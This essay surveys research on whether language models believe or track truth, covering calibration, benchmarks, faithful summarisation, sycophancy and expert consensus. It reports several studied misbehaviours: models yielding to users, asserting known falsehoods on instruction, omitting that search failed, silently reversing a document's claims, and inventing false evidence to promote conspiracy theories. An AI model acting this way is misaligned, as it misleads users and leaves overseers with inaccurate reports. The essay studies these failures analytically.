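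He answers that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by filtering the training data and choosing which replies to reward. They train the model on text, not on measurements of planets or patients, and call it a model of language. It also processes fragments of words, such as "und", "es" and "ired" for "undesired", which do not stand for parts of anything in the world. He concludes that a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the user imagines an exchange with a helpful assistant, and the output is a prop that suggests how the exchange would go.

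Mallory (2023) reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Ruyant explains that this view is attractive because it avoids having to either credit chatbots with remarkable mental capacities or suppose that millions of users are badly deluded. People who chat with a machine while knowing what it is are no more deluded than people who cry at a play.

The argument from word fragments is weak. The letters in "Venus is a planet" don't stand for parts of Venus either, but the sentence is still about Venus. The argument from training is stronger, though Ruyant limits his claim to systems that don't learn from direct inputs from the world. The argument is less clear-cut for models that developers also train on images or the results of running programs.

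The main difficulty is that people may use a chatbot's replies outside the game. Suppose a chatbot playing a doctor gives a dose for a child's medicine. The reply may be exactly what a doctor in the story would say, yet the dose may be ten times too high. Reynolds points out more generally that the same sentence can be correct in the game and false about the world. Ruyant's account allows for this, because he thinks fictional text becomes real when someone adopts it, as when a student submits a generated essay or a bridge that an engineer imagined is built. He also thinks companies encourage misuse by presenting chatbots as assistants, and would prefer that they present chatbots as openly fictional human characters. But parents who follow the dosage advice adopt it as soon as they measure out the medicine, and it makes little difference to them whether the advice began as fiction.

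### Belief judged by its role

A system might have beliefs even if it never asserts anything. On a functional view, a belief is a state that fits with the system's other beliefs, guides what the system does and changes in response to evidence, so researchers can test for belief without first settling whether a machine has inner experience.

Models do not always give consistent answers. The model that gave the time in Tokyo abandoned its answer after one challenge, and the chat models that Ying and colleagues tested sometimes dropped theirs to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a person might do either out of politeness while still holding the original view, so changing an answer does not prove that the model had no belief.

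Othello-GPT, which Reynolds discusses, is one of the clearest examples of an internal representation guiding a model's behaviour. Researchers trained the model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's outputs changed. This result may not extend to beliefs about vaccines, because the sequence of moves in Othello completely determines the position on the board, while no amount of text determines the state of the world that completely.

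Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested the response to evidence. They used Bayesian epistemology, which treats a belief as a degree of confidence that should follow the rules of probability. If H is a hypothesis, E a piece of evidence and θ the background knowledge, then:

- E confirms H if P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ)
- E disconfirms H if P(H | E, θ) < P(H | θ)
- E is irrelevant to H if P(H | E, θ) = P(H | θ)

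The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and school mathematics, with and without a passage of evidence. They altered the passages in various ways and recorded how confident the models said they were. They also estimated confidence from the models' word probabilities and from repeated sampling. These were GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions, using stated confidence:

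| Passage supplied | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Correct supporting passage | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Correct passage with false sentences added | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Correct answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 0.902 | 88% |
| False passage | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Passage belonging to another question | 0.861 | 70% |

The correct passage raised confidence, as it should. The unrelated passage should have left confidence unchanged, but lowered it more than the false passage did. In a separate test, both models stated higher confidence when a passage came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, though their accuracy did not always improve. The most striking failure was on the mathematics problems, where supplying false working raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

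Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow the Bayesian rules only in part. But the experiment tests this less directly than the formulas suggest, because it averages the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives, and that answer can change when the passage does. GPT-3.5-turbo may have switched to the answer that the false working supported. Someone who trusted a misleading textbook would do the same, and would reasonably feel more confident after reading it. A better test would fix one hypothesis and ask the model how probable it is before and after seeing the evidence. Both models are also several generations old.

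In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models grasp the link between asserting something and believing it, using a puzzle from G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing that it is.

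The researchers wrote 200 sentences of this kind, attributed them to a speaker called Robin, and asked 12 models whether what Robin said made sense. Nearly all the models ranked the sentences as people do, as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than flat contradictions. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and by 40 for models that did not. For ordinary sentences, it rose by only 6 and 15 points.

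So the models distinguished asserting from reading aloud. The researchers then tested whether this came from thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations, such as one in which Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. A listener who reasons about speakers should connect the two ratings by the rule

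P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

Once Robin has said the sentence, the models should therefore rule out any situation in which she would never say it, but they often did not. Models that reasoned first kept 27% to 58% of the situations they should have excluded, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues infer that the models had learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and were recalling a rule.

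None of this shows that models lack beliefs, because the questions were about Robin's beliefs, not the models' own. The researchers also gave the two-part test only to models, and people might be inconsistent on it too. But the study does undermine the assumption that if a chatbot can discuss assertion and belief correctly, its own replies must express beliefs.

One influential proposal is that knowledge must come from a reliable process. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that, on this view, a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it tracks truth reliably. But a single model carries out many processes, and their reliability can differ. It may be reliable at answering medical questions overall but not at answering questions about last week's drug recalls from memory.

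### Whether the facts can still correct the answer

Reynolds offers a way to draw these distinctions that doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs. He looks at how an error would be discovered and lead to a better answer. He assesses the model together with any records, tools, checkers and human reviewers active for a particular task.

A model trained on textbooks benefits from the measurements and arguments that led people to correct them, although it has measured nothing itself. This works only if the corrections were meant to make the textbooks match the facts and their effects survived training. Propagandists also revise their work many times, but they do so to suit the party line or to persuade more people.

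Once training ends, new facts can no longer reach the model this way. For a system to detect and repair a fresh error, Reynolds argues, it must meet five conditions, each of which comes in degrees. Suppose that a regulator recalled a batch of vaccine yesterday, and a nurse asks a chatbot whether the batch is safe to use:

| Condition | Model without search | Model with search |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the facts can reach the system | No, since training ended before the recall | Yes, if the search finds the recall notice |
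| The system can register a mismatch | No, since it has nothing current to compare its answer with | Yes, if it compares its answer with the notice |
| The check does not repeat the original error | Unlikely, since checking its own answer draws on the same training | Yes, if the notice is independent of whatever misled the model |
| The mismatch is specific enough to guide a correction | No, since it has detected none | Yes, if the notice identifies the batch |
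| The system can improve its answer in time | Only if the nurse supplies the correction, and only for that conversation | Yes, if the notice changes the reply |

The conditions have to hold along a single path. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the warnings, the readings stay wrong. Search can fail in similar ways. The index may be out of date, or the system may retrieve only part of a document or a page that uses the same words but answers a different question. Search also can't supply facts that nobody has recorded, such as a patient's current temperature.

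Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" broadly, for any regular pattern of support for getting things right. His five conditions come closer to the stricter sense, in which an answer would change if the facts did. But if a chatbot with search has a system prompt telling it to follow the CDC's page on autism and vaccines, it could meet all five conditions on what the CDC says without tracking the facts about vaccines.

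Reynolds's account still needs testing. He proposes giving medical systems two sets of questions, one that guidelines can answer and one that requires a current measurement of the patient. His account predicts that search will help mainly with the first set and measuring tools with the second. He acknowledges that a simpler theory, based only on how much relevant information the system received, would predict the same pattern. The extra detail in his account is justified only if it predicts results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory does.

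### What it would mean for a model to hold objective truth

If Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right, the phrase "the model holds objective truth" is misleading even when every answer is correct, because "holds" suggests a concern for truth that the system lacks. Almotahari's comparison with clocks allows a weaker reading, in which the model holds truth as an almanac does and users need separate grounds for relying on it. For Ruyant, the phrase attributes truth to the wrong thing, because a generated text becomes a claim about the world only when a person adopts it, and that person is then responsible for it.

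The phrase could be literally correct only on the functional view of belief. But the same kind of state can also hold a falsehood, as it did when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on thousands of forged documents about baking temperatures. Reynolds's account doesn't yield a single answer for a whole model, because the same model might be well corrected on the boiling point of water, poorly corrected on a rare disease, and unable to take account of a recall issued yesterday unless it is connected to a search engine.

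A duty of accurate output does not depend on which of these positions is right. Inspectors can test a chatbot by comparing its answers with established facts, much as they test a shop's scales with known weights. The duty would fall on the company that supplies the system, which can change the training, add a search tool or restrict what the system answers. Marchal and colleagues likewise set aside whether AI systems can form justified beliefs, arguing that what matters for safety is how the systems affect people and other systems. The duty would have to cover how firmly an answer is worded as well as its content, as DeVilling's example of the trivia answers shows. Enforcing it would also require a way to establish the facts, which is much harder for a contested claim than for a recall notice.

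A duty of honesty is different, because honesty means not saying what one believes to be false. If the model trained on the forged baking documents really believes that cakes usually bake at 450°F, it is being honest when it tells a user so, even though it is wrong. That reply would not break a rule against insincerity, but it would break a rule requiring accuracy, whether or not the model believes anything.

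## How training shapes what a model presents as true, and what tests find

A company with a duty to supply accurate answers would need to know where its chatbot's errors come from. For example, climate scientists broadly agree that human activity is the main cause of the warming since 1950. A chatbot may state this firmly, hedge it or dispute it, depending on the training text, the filtering of sources, the ratings in post-training, the system prompt and any live search.

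### From web pages to an answer

Training a model to predict text gives no special weight to climate scientists. It favours whatever people wrote most often in a given kind of text, so the model starts out closer to the majority of pages than to the majority of experts. Truth still has some advantage when people make different mistakes, but Krestnikov's experiments suggest that it loses most of this advantage when they all make the same one. People who deny that humans are causing global warming fall somewhere in between, because they give different explanations (the sun, volcanoes, faulty thermometers) but reach the same conclusion.

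The wording of the training text matters too. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article from the US law firm ZwillGen, gives the example of a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often fails when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Both questions are about the same fact, but people rarely write it with the mother's name first.

Developers also filter the text before training. If they drop low-quality blogs and include more journal articles, the claim that human activity is warming the climate becomes more common relative to its denial. This shifts the model from the opinion of everyone who writes online toward that of people who publish in journals, which makes it more accurate on climate. But where the journals share a mistake, the model becomes more likely to repeat it, because filtering removes informed dissenters along with cranks.

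The evaluators who compare replies in post-training may be people or other AI models. A common method gives each reply a score r and fits the scores to the evaluators' choices using the formula

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the same function that truth probes use. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Truth does not appear in the formula, and it affects the scores only through the evaluators' choices. An evaluator who checks the climate claim pushes the model toward the truth. One who doubts the claim and likes to be agreed with pushes it toward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. ZwillGen notes that models drift this way because users prefer validation.

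Developers can work to reduce sycophancy and hallucination (presenting false or invented information as fact). Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinated less. It adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can also overcorrect.

The system prompt can override much of what a model learns in training. A company could tell its chatbot to follow the latest international climate assessment, or to treat the cause of global warming as an open question. Models differ in how readily they follow instructions to state falsehoods. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low.

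Live search can bring in measurements made after training ended, but the answer then depends on which pages the search returns. A user who asks for "proof that the warming is natural" will probably get pages that claim to offer it. Sellers also publish many pages that a search can return. In a study described in Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which some clinics promote stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers.

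Search can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models received a task that needed search while the search tool was unavailable. Testers counted how often the final message omitted this fact. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

### When training overrides a source

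Finding the right document helps only if the model reports the document's contents accurately. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template, which presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One made a claim that models accept, and the other made a conflicting claim. In the climate example, one would attribute the warming mainly to human activity and the other mainly to the sun.

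The researchers asked 22 versions of various models to summarise the documents. A faithful summary reports the document's claim whether or not it is true, and may add a separate disclaimer. The measure was

FaithGap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of conflicting claims (%).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the first kind faithfully but only 66.7% of the second, a gap of 32.3 percentage points and the largest in the study when models summarised without reasoning first. To find the cause, the researchers compared versions of the openly available Tulu-3 models saved at successive stages of post-training:

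| Model | Gap after imitating sample replies | Gap after training on preferred and rejected replies | Gap in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points | 23.2 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points | 31.4 points |

The last stage of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. It narrowed the gap slightly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that evaluators had rejected faithful summaries of false or offensive documents as harmful, and that the models generalised from this.

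The preference training also changed how the model failed. On documents about sensitive topics such as health misinformation, the larger Tulu model reversed the document's claim without saying so in 6.2% of summaries before the training and 46.9% after it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did this. It mostly failed by refusing, which a user can see.

A summary that reverses a document's claim may leave the reader with a true belief about the climate but a false one about the document. This is a problem for anyone checking what a paper or a health agency said. It would be worse if the document reported a real discovery that contradicted the accepted view, because the summary might replace the discovery with the old view without telling the reader. The experiment did not test this, because the conflicting claims it used were false or offensive. On political, historical and unsettled scientific questions,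 every model summarised at least 86.6% of the documents faithfully, so the problem seems to arise mainly where training has given a model a firm answer.

### Whether an unaltered model exists

In a 2026 filing, three US advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that undoing the changes made at each stage of training would not recover a truthful model, because no truthful original exists. They were responding to a draft policy on AI accuracy in which the US Federal Trade Commission assumed something like the opposite. The training text records only part of how people use language. A model fitted to it is "accurate" in the strict technical sense when it matches the probabilities of that text, whether or not what it says about the world is true. Such a model is also of little practical use until someone trains it to answer questions,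 which requires choosing which answers are better. The filing quotes David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who expect even a representative panel of evaluators to reproduce the norms and assumptions of its own society and time.

ZwillGen adds that many questions have no best answer for a model to depart from. Its staff asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chatbots named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford.

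The argument refutes the idea of a natural, truthful model, but it doesn't follow that all models are equally accurate. Thermometers are also products of design choices, and some are more accurate than others. ZwillGen itself calls accuracy an engineered target, which implies that developers can come closer to it or miss it. The advocacy groups accept that individual facts in an output can be right or wrong, but they call it incoherent to apply "accuracy" to a language model's behaviour as a whole. That goes too far, because a tester can give models the same set of questions with known answers and count how many each gets right.

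A model's accuracy score depends on the test questions. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition, which worked well on white men and poorly on women and people with darker skin. Whether such a system counted as accurate depended on whose faces were in the test. A regulator who wants to show that a developer made a model less accurate therefore has to specify the questions and the measure, and compare two actual versions of the model.

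### Stated confidence and the record

Accuracy also leaves open how sure a model should sound. Suppose a model makes 100 scientific claims, says it is 90% sure of each, and is right on 70. A user who took the confidence at face value would expect about 10 errors but would get 30. The model is overconfident by 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. (The AI forecasts described earlier were slightly more overconfident than this.)

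The Brier score measures the cost. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better:

(70 × (0.9 − 1)² + 30 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 100 = 0.25

If the model's stated confidence had been 70% each time, its score would have been 0.21. The 0.04 difference is the square of the 0.20 gap, and lowering the stated confidence alone would remove it. The remaining 0.21 comes from giving right and wrong claims the same confidence. To reduce it, the model would have to distinguish right claims from wrong ones more accurately.

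Averages can hide poor calibration. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure of 100 claims and is right on 70, then says it is 60% sure of another 100 and is right on 80. Across all 200 claims, its average confidence is 75% and it is right 75% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore group claims by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which here gives 20 percentage points.

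Calibration also determines when a model should decline to answer. If a test gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for "I don't know", a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points from answering. Answering pays only if p is above 0.5. A model that is overconfident by 20 points will answer questions on which it puts its chances at 60%, though it is right on only 40% of them, and will lose 0.2 points on each on average. If the test counts only correct answers, guessing costs nothing, and a developer who trains a model to do well on it will end up with a model that guesses.

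### Factual recall in current models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses this scoring on questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered partly.

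*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in November 2025, when the most accurate models got 39% of the questions right. In the table below, figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and the "Wrong" column gives the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
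| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | about 40% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

The Gemini figures come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the Fable 5.1 figures come from an earlier results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In October 2026 the company removed questions that most models could already answer, so the test was harder for Fable 5.2 than for the others, and the table probably understates the improvement.

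Two Gemini 4 models now have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low rate does not require much knowledge. A model that answers 5 questions in 100 correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines the rest has a rate of about 5%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Developers also accept more wrong answers in exchange for fewer declined questions, or the reverse. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, which left it with a slightly lower net score.

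OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. These are unusually difficult cases, so they don't show how often the model errs in ordinary use.

TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions that Armstrong and colleagues used, is now mainly of historical interest. It dates from 2021, and models may have been trained on its published questions and answers. Artificial Analysis checks for this by keeping some questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

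### Health questions

Medical advice is harder to grade than factual recall because an answer can be entirely accurate and still omit an important warning. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, describe NOHARM, a study in which 29 physicians developed a benchmark of 100 clinical cases. The share of responses with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures do not count actual injuries to patients. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

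Newer models do better on at least one related test. On HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks for clinicians, OpenAI reports scores of 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. Longer answers tend to earn more points on such tests, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. To correct for this, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

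McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, points to questions such as whether magnesium helps people sleep, where the evidence is often thin, and says chatbots almost never answer "we don't know". McNeil founded Metafact, which competes with chatbots for health questions, so he has an interest in criticizing them. But his criticism fits DeVilling's point that evaluators teach models to sound sure.

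### Sceptical users

Sycophancy should be easy to see on settled science, because a sycophantic model should hedge or give false balance when a user doubts that people are warming the planet. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts asked about established facts, and others presented a myth as the user's own view. Cheon kept the question the same while changing the user's attitude from neutral to concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 replies.

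A judge scoring the replies from 0 to 3 found almost no change, so Cheon measured how often the replies used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or suggest two equal sides. On climate, Llama's rate of assertive phrases nearly tripled in reply to strong scepticism, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 while its tone softened, and Mistral's hardly changed (0.002). None of the models moved toward false balance. When a judge compared Llama's replies in pairs, it rated the reply to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time.

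Cheon then trained probes to tell from the activations whether a prompt was neutral or strongly sceptical. The probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral stayed steady because it barely represented the user's doubt, which is what "robust for the wrong reasons" means. Such steadiness may not last, since Mistral's replies became more assertive over five turns of growing scepticism.

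The other models did not always hold steady either. In the five-turn conversations, Qwen's assertiveness fell by 0.22 points, and Llama stated facts less firmly (down 0.38) while correcting myths more firmly (up 0.50). A single sceptical message also weakened Llama's corrections of vaccine myths but strengthened its corrections of climate myths. The claim that models do not retreat therefore holds only for some models, topics and lengths of conversation.

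The evidence for the explanation based on activations is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour. Sceptical prompts contain different words from neutral ones, so a probe could distinguish them by wording even if the model doesn't represent doubt. When Cheon replaced Llama's activations for sceptical prompts with those for neutral ones, the effect on its replies was not statistically decisive. All three models are also far smaller than the leading chatbots.

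Another reason not to treat Llama's firmer replies to sceptics as a success is that they are still a reaction to the user, even though they are the opposite of flattery. A user's doubt alone is not evidence about the climate. A model that tracked the truth would be equally confident whoever was asking, and would change its answer only in response to an argument or data.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

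Instructions can have a much larger effect than a user's tone. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model told to argue either for or against it. In one conversation, a participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99. It fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

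The first three experiments used GPT-4o: a version without safeguards, the standard version, and the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. An AI fact-checker with live search rated the claims. These were the results when the researchers told the models to promote the theory:

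| Model | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-4o was about as good at lowering belief in conspiracy theories as at raising it until the researchers added the accuracy instruction. That instruction made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but its arguments against them still lowered belief by about 11 points, almost the same as before. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory, which shows that developers can build in a similar constraint, though the results for the other three newer models show that they do not always do so.

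This directly supports the reply to the no-baseline argument. The model made far fewer false claims after a short change to its instructions, with its weights unchanged, so it must already have been able to tell true claims from false ones fairly well.

The instruction worked partly because GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations, and belief in those fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect while saying mostly true things. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Someone could do the same with the climate claim by pointing out that the climate changed many times before humans existed. A rule that only requires each sentence to be true would allow this, because the statement is true even though it suggests a false conclusion about the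 warming since 1950.

### Whose word a model accepts

A chatbot that searches the web also has to weigh sources. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) studied how six models weigh scientific and spiritual testimony. In one experiment, the models rated meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had rated the physicist 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale, but the models mostly preferred the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, most of them switched to the physicist. The models seem to have matched the speaker to the style of the statement, which doesn't show whether the statement is true.

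Another experiment gave the models better evidence. Two villagers had forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks, and one had been right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorsed explanations for local events, such as that goat pens or spirits had caused a fever. Five of the six models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points higher out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed it. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. If the better forecaster credited a river spirit for the forecasts, the models also gave less weight to that person's natural explanations, although the forecasting record was the same.

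Guan suggests two possible causes. Training text often presents mystery as acceptable in religion but as a defect in science, and post-training may teach models to respect religious belief while demanding evidence for scientific claims. Comparing models before and after post-training would help separate these causes, but Guan has not yet done so. The first experiment also used only two statements of each kind.

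Guan also describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) that attributes altered answers to real news outlets whose reliability others have scored. It separates two failures that look alike from outside, since a model may misjudge an outlet's reliability or judge it correctly but fail to use that judgement. Better information about outlets would help only with the first. Even perfect ratings would have limits, because a newspaper can be reliable on elections and poor on climate science.

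### When the answer key is the consensus

Cheon's test measures how firmly a model asserts the scientific consensus, and HealthBench marks a model's answers against criteria that physicians wrote. Such tests can show that a model departs from expert opinion, but not why it agrees when it does.

A test of 100 scientific questions might use the consensus as its answer key. If the consensus is wrong on three of them and nobody knows it, a model that always repeats the consensus scores 100, while one that always gives the true answer scores 97. If the consensus is right on every question, both score 100, so the truthful model can never score higher. Calibration scores have the same limit because someone has to decide which claims were correct, and AI fact-checkers have it when they rely on what they find online.

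To tell the two models apart, researchers need answers that do not come from current opinion, such as a computer-checked proof, a new measurement or an event that happened after training. For example, they could ask specialists and a model which recent medical findings will hold up in large trials that have not yet been run. A model that only repeated the specialists' majority view would never disagree with it. A model that tracked the evidence better would disagree more often on findings where the specialists turned out to be wrong than on findings where they turned out to be right.

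## When scientific agreement is evidence of truth

Grading a model's answers against the scientific consensus makes sense only if scientists who agree are usually right. Most people have to assume this on most subjects. Few people who ask a chatbot about the climate could assess the measurements themselves, and a model trained on text has only what people have written about those measurements. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two specialists who contradict each other when the novice has no reliable opinion on the subject.

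Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, a novice can judge experts by indirect evidence, including how they handle each other's arguments, their qualifications and interests, how many other experts agree with them, and how often they have been right before. Goldman rates track record highly because a novice can sometimes check it. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

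Counting the experts on each side is easier, but it can mislead. If a thousand disciples repeat whatever their guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, explains Goldman's reasoning: a second person's agreement counts only so far as that person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. The same test applies to a whole community, and Bayes' theorem puts it in numbers:

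odds after learning of the agreement = odds before × P(agreement | claim true) / P(agreement | claim false)

If scientists are nine times as likely to agree on a claim when it is true as when it is false, their agreement raises the odds that it is true from even to 9 to 1. In the Soviet Union, scientists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation risked the Gulag. Many would have endorsed it whether or not it was true, so the ratio was close to 1 and their agreement was almost no evidence for it.

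*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that agreement can be evidence of truth even when people do not form their views independently. For instance, the disciples may have chosen their guru after leaving others whose predictions failed. The number of disciples would then be some evidence in the guru's favour, even though none of them has checked the latest claim.

### A majority of independent judges

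The best-known mathematical argument for trusting numbers is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that n judges, an odd number, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and whether one judge is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

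where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k judges are right. Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

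Real experts read the same papers and learn the same methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, a common formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Even a correlation of 0.1 between judges makes 101 of them equivalent to 101/11, or about nine, independent judges. Nine independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time. Adding more judges hardly helps, because even a thousand with the same correlation are equivalent to only 9.9 independent ones.

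The 73% is an approximation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes how errors average out. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose that all 101 judges copy one judge in a tenth of cases and vote independently in the rest. The correlation is still 0.1, but the majority is right about 94% of the time.

Judges can make correlated errors even if they never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not remove the influences they share. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that members of many expert panels see the same body of evidence, which may be misleading.

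Suppose the evidence points to the right answer in 80% of cases, and each judge is then right 65% of the time. In the other 20% the evidence misleads, and each judge is right only 40% of the time. Overall, each judge is right 60% of the time. A majority of 101 judges will almost always be right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it misleads, so it will be right in about 80% of cases. Adding judges can't raise that figure, though better evidence could.

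Asking several chatbots instead of one runs into the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Someone who gets the same medical answer from three chatbots should therefore be less reassured than if three doctors had examined the patient separately.

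### When knowledge explains the agreement

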